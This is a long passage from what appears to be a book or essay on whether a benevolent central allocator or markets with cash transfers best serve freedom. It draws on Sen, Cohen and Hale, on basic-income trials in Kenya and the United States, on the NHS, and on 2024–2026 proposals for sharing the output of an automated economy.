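A minimum that nobody can withdraw would protect Ruth from the steward. A defender can go further and claim that a benevolent allocator would leave most people much freer than they are now, because lack of resources is one of the main things that stop people from living as they choose. Researchers have tested part of this claim in Kenya and the United States by giving people money without conditions and recording what they did with it.

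### Capabilities and real freedom

Amartya Sen uses the term "functionings" for the things a person actually does or is, such as eating well or taking part in village life. A person's capability, or substantive freedom, is the range of functionings she could choose from. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could have eaten more.

Sen also points out that people need different amounts of money to do the same things. Before his hip operation, Ruth's father needed a taxi to reach shops that his neighbors walked to, so the same income gave him less freedom than it gave them. A steward that knew about his hip could send him more, and in this respect it could do better than equal payments.

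The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs wants to give everyone the means to do whatever they might want to do, which he calls real freedom. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he argues that a free society protects people's rights, including their rights over themselves, and then gives the person with the fewest opportunities as many as possible. Because he counts what people *might* want, persuading Ruth to want less would not make her freer.

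Van Parijs concludes that a government should pay everyone the highest income the economy can sustain, whether or not they work. He prefers cash because it doesn't favor one way of life over another. A disabled person would get extra help as long as there was someone else whose abilities and resources everybody, whatever their tastes, would prefer to the disabled person's.

The usual objection is that a surfer who lives on such an income lives off other people's work. The political theorist Jon Elster thought most workers would see the proposal as a way for the lazy to exploit the industrious. In a fully automated economy, machines would do the work that supports the surfer, so the objection would lose most of its force.

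### How property restricts freedom

Defenders of free markets can reply that money gives people means, not freedom. In *Freedom and Money*, Cohen sets out their argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Interference by other people reduces freedom, but a lack of means does not.
2. People without money lack means, but they do not face interference.
3. So poverty does not reduce freedom.
4. A government's main task is to protect freedom.
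5. So relieving poverty is not part of that task.

Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls accepted the third step but rejected the fourth, and they wanted governments to relieve poverty. Cohen thinks they should have rejected the third step too. Rawls held that poverty makes a person's liberties worth less to her without reducing them. Cohen replies that money often removes constraints that the law enforces, as Neufeld (2017) explains in *Freedom, money and justice as fairness*.

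Cohen rejects the second step, because somebody will stop a person who takes a jacket without paying. Jacobin's *A Lack of Money Means a Lack of Freedom* (2023) compares a traveler who can't afford a plane ticket to one on the US government's No Fly List, since guards would keep both off the plane. Cohen counts this as interference even if the traveler stays home, because somebody would stop her if she tried to board.

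Cohen compares money to a ticket issued by the state that lists what its holder may do. An ordinary ticket might allow one journey, while money allows a choice between this journey, that coat or a month of dinners. How much interference a steward's allotment removed would depend on its form. If the steward sent Ruth three particular items, she would have one possible combination. If it let her pick any three from a list of ten, she would have 120. His argument therefore supports giving people resources, preferably as credits rather than deliveries.

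Some libertarians answer that guards who protect an airline's property don't reduce anyone's freedom, because nobody they turn away had a right to a seat. Cohen replies that by this reasoning a justly convicted murderer would be free in his cell. A harder problem is that a transfer makes whoever pays for it less free, because they can no longer use what they gave up. Whether a transfer increases freedom overall depends on how much each person's options matter, though abundance would reduce the payer's loss.

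The American lawyer Robert Hale (1923) made a related argument about work in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*. He considers a worker who owns nothing. Property law forbids the worker to eat any food, farm any field or use any machine without its owner's consent. Unless some owner gives him what he needs, he must work for one or starve. The harder it is for him to find another job, the more power an employer has over him.

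Hale called property coercive, but he did not think that was enough to condemn it. He thought workers also coerce employers by threatening to leave, and that nearly all incomes come from such pressure. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a recent reply to Hale, objects that by his logic a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. It recommends judging coercion instead by what alternatives people have and how directly someone compels them. The kidney example is a good objection to Hale's broad use of "coercion", but it does much less to weaken his account of the worker, who has few alternatives by any standard.

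A guaranteed income would let that worker refuse every employer. But Hale thought employers paid workers more than they needed to stay alive and fit for work only out of generosity or fear that they would leave. Under full automation, people would have no work to withhold, so they would have to rely on the steward's generosity or on rules that someone else could enforce.

### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

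In 2018 the charity GiveDirectly began the largest randomized trial of a basic income so far. It promised every adult in 44 villages in two poor Kenyan counties $0.75 a day for twelve years, enough for basic food and perhaps some health care and schooling. Adults in another 80 villages got the same payments for two years, and those in 71 villages got about $500 as a lump sum. Another 100 villages received nothing. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared the villages after almost two years, when all three paid groups had received about the same amount. Two of the researchers are also directors of GiveDirectly.

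People with twelve-year payments worked less for others and more for themselves, without working less overall. Households did about 100 fewer hours of paid work a year, from an average of 1,032, and about 96 more hours in their own non-farm businesses. Their villages had 14 percent more enterprises, and those enterprises earned 52 percent more after costs, not counting the family's own labor. Most of the growth was in shops.

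Wages for hired workers rose too. Hale would expect this when workers can afford to refuse a job, but Banerjee and colleagues think it happened mainly because people with more money to spend increased the demand for labor.

The promise of long-term payments seems to have mattered as well as the money. Villages with twelve-year payments gained about ten enterprises on average and those with two-year payments about three, though chance could explain that difference. People who expected ten more years of income put far more into savings clubs, where members take turns receiving the pot, so that small monthly payments can become enough money to stock a shop. The $500 payments increased business at least as much, adding about 15 enterprises per village, but they reduced depression only about half as much.

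In villages without payments, 47 percent of people had signs of depression. The figure was 8 percentage points lower in the twelve-year villages, where people also ate more and rated their lives slightly better. Children's growth and schooling did not measurably improve. People in the twelve-year villages reported slightly less control over their lives, which the researchers found puzzling. The drop is small and may be due to chance, but it matters for any plan to make people depend on one provider, because depending on a distant charity may make people feel less in charge even when it makes them happier.

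### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

American cities and charities ran at least 122 smaller trials between 2017 and 2025, according to Corinth and Mayhew's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026). These trials paid more than 40,000 people an average of about $12,000 each. OpenResearch, a nonprofit laboratory founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to The 19th (2024), organized a study with payments three times as large.

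*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a study of 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 whose households had earned an average of about $29,900 a year. From November 2020, two charities paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years and paid the rest $50 a month.

Recipients worked 1 to 2 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by about as much. For each dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less. In the revised results of January 2026, recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job, compared with 2.0 points in the 2024 abstract of the *NBER Working Paper*. The revised figure combines surveys with state employment records, which show a larger drop than the surveys do.

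Many supporters of basic income hope it will let people hold out for better jobs. Recipients did stay out of work longer, averaging 8.6 months at a time instead of 7.8. They were more likely to look for work but applied for fewer jobs. But the jobs they took were no better on any of the many measures the researchers tried, and the results rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour.

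Recipients took more interest in starting a business, but the study did not find that more of them started one. Among people who got $50 a month, 12 percent moved to a different local labor market, and the larger payments raised that share by 1.8 points. Few of those moves took people to areas with noticeably better job prospects.

The health results were also mixed. Stress, mental health and access to food improved in the first year, but the gains soon faded even though the payments continued. Recipients reported more disabilities, perhaps because they saw doctors more often and got more diagnoses. A companion paper, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025), found that parents spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely.

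*U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* (Knight, 2026) describes a review of 115 studies of 72 cash programs in low- and middle-income countries, where people in the programs worked more on average, not less. A Kenyan villager may lack the money to stock a new shop, so cash can create work for her. Most of the Americans had no similar opportunity that a few thousand dollars would open up, and they spent much of the time they gained on leisure.

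### Who controls the money at home

A payment to a household can leave one member as dependent as before. GiveDirectly therefore paid each adult separately, so a woman who left her partner would keep her own payments. Reports of domestic violence fell in all three paid groups, but only the fall in the lump-sum group was statistically significant. In the American study, the payments had no net effect on marriage or divorce.

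How the money arrives can matter too. In *Digital Cash Transfers, Privacy and Women's Empowerment*, Greco, Gulesci and colleagues (2025) found that sending money to women's phones in Uganda gave them more say in household decisions, but handing over banknotes did more to reduce violence by partners, especially when both spouses knew about the money. Privacy may help a woman control her income without making her safer.

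Paying women does not always give them more control. El-Enbaby, Gilligan and colleagues (2025) found in *Cash Transfers, Gender Norms, and Women's Control over Decision-Making in Egypt* that Egypt's national cash program greatly reduced the say in decisions of women who had no education. A steward that gave Ruth and Tom separate allotments would remove one source of power within their marriage, but it couldn't assume they would then have an equal say.

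### Why income is a poor measure of freedom

The American payments did harm if judged by earnings, but by Van Parijs's standard they probably did some good, because people who chose to work less had gained an option they valued. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes this as more agency to make work decisions that suit their circumstances.

Another Kenyan study, *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025), examined GiveDirectly's earlier one-time payments of $1,000. Infant deaths fell by 48 percent, and women worked 51 percent fewer hours in late pregnancy and the months after giving birth, according to Semafor's *Cash transfers reduced infant mortality in Kenya, study says* (2025). GiveDirectly reports that deaths fell most when the money came in the weeks before the birth, when it could help mothers rest, eat better and reach a clinic. Those weeks of rest would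 look like a loss in a table of hours worked. After the payments ended, infant mortality largely returned to its earlier level.

Averages can also hide freedom because people use it differently. Suppose the American recipients had used their money for a hundred different purposes, so that each became only 1 percentage point more common. If 5 percent of people did a given thing anyway, the typical chance difference between the two groups would be

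√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/1000 + 1/2000)) ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

A study of this size would usually miss a 1-point rise, so it could find no clear change in any of the hundred activities even though every recipient had done something new. Vivalt and colleagues similarly write that the main benefits may lie in wider choice, even if few people use the money for any one purpose.

This argument conveniently lets supporters of cash count a null result as hidden freedom, so they need independent evidence that people's options grew. The extra moves are such evidence, and so is the shift away from wage work in Kenya. The faded gains in well-being don't show that the options disappeared, since people get used to good fortune as well as bad. Similarly, Sen distrusts happiness as a measure because very poor people may learn to be content with little.

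### What the payers did not control

These experiments are good evidence that resources can enlarge freedom. They are much weaker evidence that a steward that allocated everything would do so, because the charities controlled only the payments. A Kenyan who opened a shop chose what to sell and bought her stock from suppliers GiveDirectly did not control. If GiveDirectly had also been the only wholesaler, it could have decided who could open a shop, and a village could have received just as much money without gaining ten enterprises.

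Recipients could also manage without the charity. Most of the Kenyan households farmed, and on average they owned 1.7 acres. Most Americans in the study could find a job. If the payments had stopped, these people would have gone back to roughly the lives they had before. The Hales could not do that, because the steward would control the farmland and machines would have taken the jobs.

The experiments are much better evidence for a guaranteed income than for a steward. To support a steward, researchers would need to compare people who spend equal credits at many sellers with people who spend them at only one, and neither trial did that.

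### The National Health Service and going private

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is closer to a steward than either experiment is, because it supplies care as well as paying for it. It runs most of the country's hospitals and, since 1948, has used taxes to treat people mostly free of charge. People can get treatment even if they are poor, unemployed or critical of the government.

The NHS also makes people less dependent on their employers. An American who gets health insurance through her job may stay with a boss she dislikes because her child needs an expensive drug. A British parent can resign and keep the same doctor. In Hale's terms, free health care weakens an employer's threat to dismiss her, even though it gives her no cash.

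But somebody has to decide which treatments to supply. A public body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), does this by comparing a treatment's cost with the quality-adjusted life years it adds. A year in full health counts as one, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction. For many years NICE generally approved treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each year gained. A drug that cost £18,000 and added half a quality-adjusted year would cost £36,000 per year gained, so NICE would often reject it. NICE publishes its reasons and people can appeal, but a patient may still value six months with her grandchildren at far more than the formula implies.

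Such a patient can pay for private treatment if she has the money. Going private lets her ask someone whose decision doesn't depend on NICE's view of what an extra half-year is worth. It also shows other people what the public service could be doing. How useful it is as an exit depends on whether she loses her public care by taking it. Until 2008, some NHS hospitals charged cancer patients for the rest of their treatment if they bought an extra drug privately. The government then let patients pay for such drugs and keep their free care, as long as the hospital gave the private treatment separately.

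In 2005 Canada's highest court ruled by four to three that Quebec's ban on private insurance for publicly covered care violated the province's charter of rights, because long waits could endanger people's lives and health. The case involved George Zeliotis, who had waited about a year for a hip replacement. Ending the ban could give patients more choice because doctors and hospitals already existed outside the public system. But if a steward allocated everything, even a private surgeon would depend on it for an operating room, drugs and electricity.

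Private care can hurt the people who stay in the NHS by drawing doctors away from them. Well-off families who leave may also stop pressing for improvements, as the best customers of Nigeria's railways did. And private care isn't an option for people who can't pay. A guaranteed income would give more people the choice, but a hip operation costs well over £10,000, so many would still depend on the NHS. They have a vote over how it is run, and they can buy almost everything else elsewhere.

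### People who have no exit now

A defender of the steward can fairly reply that many people have no real exit today, so they would not lose one. In the Kenyan study, 85 percent of households had gone hungry at least once in the year before it began. An employer who polices a cleaner's opinions has the kind of power Elizabeth Anderson describes, and a cleaner with no savings can't easily leave. She may have twenty landlords to choose from, but if they all want a deposit she doesn't have, she can't rent from any of them.

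This reply is right about the people it describes. Nearly all defenses of markets in this debate rest on the assumption that a person has something to spend or can do work that others want. For a family without either, a steward that supplied a home, medicine and a kiln would remove far more interference than it introduced. It would also replace the landlord, the lender and the boss, each of whom can now make the family's life miserable.

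The experiments suggest a cheaper way to help such people. Kenyans who received 75 cents a day gained enough independence to work less for others, without anyone taking over the shops. So the reply does not show that a steward is better than a guaranteed income with many sellers.

But the defender can also point out that if full automation arrived and nobody provided that income, the Hales would face Hale's problem in its purest form. Other people would own all the food, land and machines, and no owner would need the family's work. Compared with that, a benevolent steward would give them much more substantive freedom and interfere with them much less. A republican could still object that they would live at the steward's mercy, though the owners would otherwise have the same kind of power over them.

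## Proposals for sharing the output of an automated economy, 2024–2026

If a few people owned the machines that did all the work, everyone else would need some claim on what the machines produced. Since 2024, an AI executive, several economists and others have proposed ways to give people one. The proposals differ mainly in whether AI systems, a government, or households that own some of the machines would have the power to allocate the output.

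### AI systems that reward people

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects people to stay economically useful for some time. If AI does 90 percent of a job better than a person can, people can concentrate on the other 10 percent and earn more for it. In the long run, though, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this no longer works. As one possibility, he mentions a capitalist economy of AI systems that would give resources to people based on "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgment ultimately derived from human values.

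Amodei mentions the idea of an AI allocating resources in one sentence and does not advocate it. He lists it beside a large basic income, which he suspects would be only a small part of a solution, and an economy run on "Whuffie points", a reputation-based currency from a science fiction novel. He thinks all these ideas have many possible problems and would need a lot of experimentation, and he warns that people would have to prevent exploitative versions. Earlier in the essay, he doubts that anyone can manage an economy except in a mostly decentralized way, and he says governments should not hand economic policy to an AI even if it could do the job. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a sequel from January 2026, says it is deeply unclear whether society is mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

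His sketch also has more than one AI system instead of a single steward, so if one refused Ruth clay, she could ask another. But if they were all copies of one model, they would probably all refuse.

A bigger difficulty is that the AI systems would have to judge what each person deserved, because people would receive resources as a reward. Hayek did not want any authority to have that power. Basing these judgments on human values would not settle disagreements like the one between Ruth and her father. If the AI systems gave engineers twice as much as potters, Ruth might give up pottery even though no one had forbidden it.

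The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied in July 2026 in *All Watched Over*. He compares such AI systems to parents who meet their children's material needs and decide how to reward or punish them, and he considers this arrangement close to a benevolent dictatorship. Barak works at OpenAI, a competitor of Amodei's company, but he was giving his own views and acknowledged Amodei's uncertainty. The comparison may be too favorable to the AI systems, since parents expect their authority to end when their children grow up.

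Barak thinks no single party should be in charge, including a government, a company or the AI itself. He writes that an AI's personality, however good, can't replace the democratic process. He admires the California hobbyists of the 1970s, who wanted computers cheap enough for ordinary people to own. AI has been moving the other way, into ever larger and more expensive data centers. He also distrusts the argument that safety requires central control. He points out that the United States did contain many Soviet spies in the 1950s, but people later decided that the loss of freedom had not been worth it.

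Barak does not explain how people without wages would get an income, but suggests the world may need a new type of economy. The Hales could have nothing to spend even in a country with dozens of competing AI systems.

### Cash, services or a share of the machines

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare the main plans for providing that income. They take AGI (artificial general intelligence) to include robots that can do physical work. They arrange most of the plans by how much control people would have over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and firms that produce income.

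| Plan | Who owns the machines | What the Hales would have |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Gifts |
| Universal basic income | Private owners, whom the government taxes | Regular cash payments |
| Universal basic services | Private owners, whom the government taxes | Free necessities, including food and housing |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government, at least in part | Dividends or public services |
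| Universal basic capital | Households, through shares | Shares that pay dividends and may carry votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Households | Machines they can direct or shut down |

Only universal basic capital, with or without the switches, gives the Hales assets of their own. Universal basic services come closest to a steward, because the government would supply the food and the apartment itself. A sovereign wealth fund can give voters a lot of influence over companies, since one large shareholder is harder to ignore than millions of small ones. But the government decides how to use that influence and who receives the dividends. Kuwait's government, which also controlled a large public income, reduced the number of people entitled to it by withdrawing some people's citizenship.

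Under a basic income, the Hales could buy assets themselves. Suppose they receive 40 a year, save a quarter of it and reinvest whatever their savings earn. If r is the yearly return, their savings will produce another 40 a year after n years, where

(1 + r)ⁿ = 5.

That takes about 33 years at a return of 5 percent and about 9 years at 20 percent. If the payments stopped before then, the family would have only part of the income it needed. A government could spare the family this wait by giving it the assets at the start.

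Trammell and Ho compare the choice between giving people cash and giving them shares to the one between cash and food stamps. People usually know best what to do with their own money, so a government needs a reason to give them shares instead. One reason is that people used to living on wages might save too little. Another is that widespread ownership protects everyone, because a few people who owned nearly all the machines, including autonomous drones, could dominate the rest. Buying and managing assets for millions of people at once may also be cheaper than having each person do it separately.

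The protection that widespread ownership provides could disappear if many families sold their shares, so the government might restrict sales. Ruth may want to sell hers to pay for a kiln, and the restriction would stop her. It would limit one of her choices in order to make her whole family more secure, which is easier to defend if the restriction covers only part of what they own.

Many people worry that a basic income would not last once its recipients had no work to withhold. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many people whose work employers do not value highly, including disabled and elderly people. This is encouraging but limited evidence about full automation, because those countries still need the work of most other citizens, many of whom have elderly parents or expect to retire themselves.

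Kill switches are meant to replace strikes in an economy where robots do all the work. People could shut down the machines they owned, as workers can now stop working. Trammell and Ho offer this mainly as an extreme illustration and warn that it could be very dangerous if done badly. One family shutting down its machines would have little effect, but a large group doing so could cut off a hospital. Still, kill switches would address a weakness of ordinary shares, which did not protect Mikhail Khodorkovsky from the Russian government. A switch that worked without a court order might have given him something to bargain with.

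Owning shares would not necessarily give the Hales a choice of suppliers either. If every household held an equal share of one company that made everything, Ruth would have dividends to spend but only one place to buy clay. She and her neighbors could vote on how to run the company, but a majority could still refuse to sell her clay.

### Can a planner do better than a market with transfers?

In *Liberalism Forever*, published in August 2026, Goldstein and Salib argue that a steward might not produce better results, the usual reason given for wanting one. They imagine a superintelligent planner that has all the information it needs and wants to maximize welfare, in a world with nothing left to invent. They think even this planner could not produce a better outcome than a market whose government redistributes income, though it might reach the same outcome with fewer resources.

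Their argument uses the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. The first, which Perrier adapted to include autonomy, states that a competitive market is efficient under certain conditions. The second states that a market can reach any efficient outcome if people start with the right amounts to spend.

Suppose Ruth and Ben have to share 10 loads of clay and 10 of timber. Ruth would spend four-fifths of any budget on clay and the rest on timber, and Ben would do the reverse. A steward that knew their tastes might send Ruth 8 loads of clay and 2 of timber, and send Ben 2 of clay and 8 of timber. A government could instead give each of them 10 credits. At a price of 1 credit a load, they would buy the same amounts, with nothing left over. If the steward preferred a plan that favored Ben, the government could match it by giving him more credits and Ruth fewer.

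The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. A steward that wanted people to be well off would choose an efficient plan, because under an inefficient one it could still make somebody better off at no one's expense. By the second welfare theorem, a market could reach the same result after some set of transfers. Goldstein and Salib allow that the planner might be cheaper to run, but they expect AI to make buying and selling very cheap too.

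This leaves the steward and the market tied, which is a strong point in favor of freedom. A defender of the steward can say that people give up some choice in return for better results, but if a market with transfers could produce the same results, they would gain nothing by giving up that choice.

However, the theorems require a market that no real country has. Buyers and sellers must be too small to influence prices, and nobody may harm others without paying for it. The second theorem also rules out large economies of scale, which an AI has if it costs billions to train but little to run. Goldstein and Salib think AI could correct some market failures by making it easier to measure pollution, detect fraud and enforce contracts. They also point out that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel no longer dominate the world, and that democracies can break up companies that grow too powerful. But where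 a market still fails, a competent steward might do better, and people would have to decide how much choice to give up for the improvement.

Efficiency is also a very low standard. If one person owned everything and the Hales owned nothing, the outcome could be efficient, because helping the family would leave the owner with less. A market can avoid this only through transfers, which somebody has to make. To match a steward's plan exactly, that person would need to know nearly as much about the family as the steward does, including how much a bad hip burdens Ruth's father. An official who could change the family's income at will would also dominate them, though without deciding what they bought. A law that gave everyone equal credits would leave much less to discretion, but it could match only some of the plans a steward might choose.

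Goldstein and Salib think it would probably still matter whether a market or a steward divided things up, even if automation made goods plentiful. People who had nearly everything they wanted could still prefer one more thing to another, which would give them a reason to trade. Population could also grow along with output, and if both grew a hundredfold, the average person would be no richer. The population argument is stronger, because a market that satisfied people slightly better than a steward would add very little to their welfare if they already had nearly everything they wanted.

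### A simulated planner with a perfect record on rights

A computer simulation from June 2026 seems to show a planner doing much better than a market. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with two kinds of market in invented economies with 150 industries. A scoring program gave each system a total loss,

L = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₁c₁₁,

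where each c measures one kind of harm, such as unmet demand, inequality, pollution or rights violations, and each w is the weight given to that harm. A lower score is better.

In the first ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.102, compared with 0.307 for an ordinary market and 0.268 for one with smoother prices and more protection against shortages. The planner also had the lowest loss in five further economies, under every set of weights, and when a program searched for shocks that would make it do worse than the markets. In a simulated fuel crisis, about 8 percent of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 78 percent under the ordinary market.

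Fernández Salguero explains that the design favored the planner. The program assigned 140 firms to the 150 industries at random and did not let firms enter an industry later. The expected number of industries without a firm was therefore

150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰ ≈ 59.

The planner set production targets for every industry and used a complete table of which industries supplied which others. It also had a rule for putting essential goods first, while the markets had no similar measure, such as rationing or emergency reserves. The results are therefore weak evidence even about efficiency.

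The test results provide no evidence about liberty, because the program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero before the tests began. Neither the planner's actions nor any shock tried in the search for damaging ones could change that number. Fernández Salguero calls this test of rights tautological.

A count of violations would give a benevolent steward a score of zero, but only because we assume it would not mistreat anyone. The score would be zero whether or not Ruth could get clay elsewhere, and whether or not voters could dismiss the steward. Pettit objects to the power a kind master holds but never uses, so counting violations does not address his objection.

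Even if the program measured violations properly, adding up weighted scores could favor a system that violates rights more. Suppose rights violations have a weight of 0.2 and all other harms together have a weight of 0.8. A planner that scores 0.5 on rights violations and 0.1 on everything else has a loss of 0.18. A market that scores 0.1 on rights violations and 0.3 on everything else has a loss of 0.26. The planner has the lower loss even though its violation score is five times as high. Fernández Salguero suggests rejecting any system that violates basic rights beyond a set limit and comparing only the rest. For the Hales, those rights would have to include the right to refuse the steward's decisions and get what they need from someone else.

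### Elections as a way to correct mistakes

In Goldstein and Salib's case for democracy, voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote out whoever is in charge, even if they do not know which policy is best. The losers accept the result because they expect another chance to win. Goldstein and Salib think democracy will matter more in the far future, when societies will have more ways to go wrong and a dictator who lived for centuries could keep a bad policy in place for just as long.

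They would let a superintelligent AI propose policies and defend them in public, but would give it no special power to impose them. They admit that such an AI might achieve little if people found its ideas too strange. Barak's view is similar. Under either arrangement, Ruth could take the AI's advice about her pottery or ignore it.

To explain why they would not gamble on good rulers, Goldstein and Salib compare two strategies using invented numbers. In one, a small group of well-meaning people seizes power and ends democracy. If they succeed, society achieves 50 percent of the best possible future, but they have only a 20 percent chance of success. In the other, society keeps markets and elections and is sure to achieve 45 percent. The expected values are

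0.2 × 50 = 10 and 1 × 45 = 45.

With these numbers, seizing power is the better bet only if its chance of success is above 90 percent (45/50). This is a good argument against building a steward whose intentions nobody can guarantee. But if we assume the steward is competent and stays benevolent, it is certain to succeed, and 50 is more than 45. Someone who still prefers elections must either value self-government for its own sake or think that a steward can mean well and still be wrong about what people need.

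An election would let people act on such a mistake without first convincing the steward, provided they noticed it and someone else could feed them afterward.

### Losing control without a steward

Markets might not protect the Hales' freedom even if nobody created a steward. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies serve people largely because they depend on people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of US spending, mostly with money they earn by working. If AI did the work instead, that money would go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to make what families want.

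People could become richer and still lose control. Suppose households account for 70 of every 100 spent in an economy. Automation then raises total spending from 100 to 10,000 and household spending from 70 to 1,400. Households have 20 times as much to spend, but their share has fallen from 70 percent to 14 percent. If every buyer spends the same fraction of their money on land, households will end up with a fifth of the land they had before, and data centers and other machine-run businesses will have most of the rest. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could no longer afford enough land, energy or food to live on.

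Decisions could shift to AI without anyone planning it, even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked. A firm that waits for people to approve every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide, so even managers who dislike the change have to go along with it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two scenarios of this kind and points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption, which is much the same assumption anyone makes in asking about a fully automated economy.

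Kulveit and colleagues do not think government payments would be enough to solve the problem. Their argument resembles Michael Ross's about oil. If a government collected its revenue from AI companies and passed some of it on to citizens, they would depend on the government, which would no longer depend on them. This is a serious objection to relying only on a basic income.

Goldstein and Salib reply that voters will not let themselves starve. If voters redistribute enough income, households will remain the main customers, and firms will keep making what households want. They also reject the comparison with oil states. A Gulf government owns the oil and needs few people to sell it, while a government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production.

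That reply works best if ownership is widespread. If ten companies owned all the machines, the government would have to listen to those companies, and the Hales would have nothing to shut down. Goldstein and Salib think voters could still tax such companies heavily or take them over, because the owners would be a small minority. They also expect large payments to households to spread ownership over time. Both answers assume that elections still decide who controls the government.

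In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) argues that people could go on voting and still lose control. He wrote the piece in his own name as the opening post for an OpenAI team's blog. He notes that rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials willing to serve, and taxpayers willing to pay. Autonomous weapons, automated offices and income from data centers could remove those needs. Ball wants several centers of power that can check one another. He does not think everyone should have as much AI power as possible, because a single malicious person could then kill thousands.

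In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how power could become concentrated in a country that never chose central planning. In this scenario, competition with China leads the US government to exempt AI companies from many rules. The companies use this advantage to take over businesses in energy, transport and other industries, and the government makes them partners in national security. They can then punish a rival firm, or a whole country, by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho thinks this would happen "less by grand design" than through a series of shortsighted steps, and that it could turn out worse than anything Hayek predicted.

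Carvalho presents this as unlikely but catastrophic. It becomes less likely if AI is cheap to build, which he thought had become more plausible after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable, inexpensive model in January 2025. But some danger would remain even then, because if rich people no longer needed anyone else's work, they would have less reason to support a basic income, no matter how many companies sold the machines.

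Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics, worries more about who would work inside the large organizations. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguishes "caretakers", whose work requires them to be in a particular place, from "networkers", who process information and could work from home during the Covid pandemic. Motors and electricity created many more jobs for networkers, and he thinks the growth of this educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can replace networkers, so organizations could become larger while fewer people direct them.

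Those jobs matter for freedom because the people who do them can refuse to cooperate, as a few members of Czechoslovakia's workplace councils did over the Charter 77 dismissals. A company run by six people and many AI systems would have fewer people who might object. Myerson also points out that those who gain from a new technology may never compensate those who lose, even if they gain enough to do so. He suggests taxing AI to pay for education and strengthening local political institutions.

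If any of these accounts is right, the Hales could end up depending on one company for nearly everything, without anyone deciding that they should and without any assurance that the company means well. The law could at least try to limit the powers of a steward it created. This counts in the steward's favor, but it is also a reason to give households their own assets and to keep companies from merging into one.

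The timing of such laws also matters. Trammell and Ho expect technology to create more ways of giving people control over machines, but they warn that fewer of them may be politically possible later. While employers still need Ruth and Tom, they can join a strike for a share in the machines that will replace them. After full automation, they could still ask for a share, but they could no longer put pressure on employers by refusing to work.
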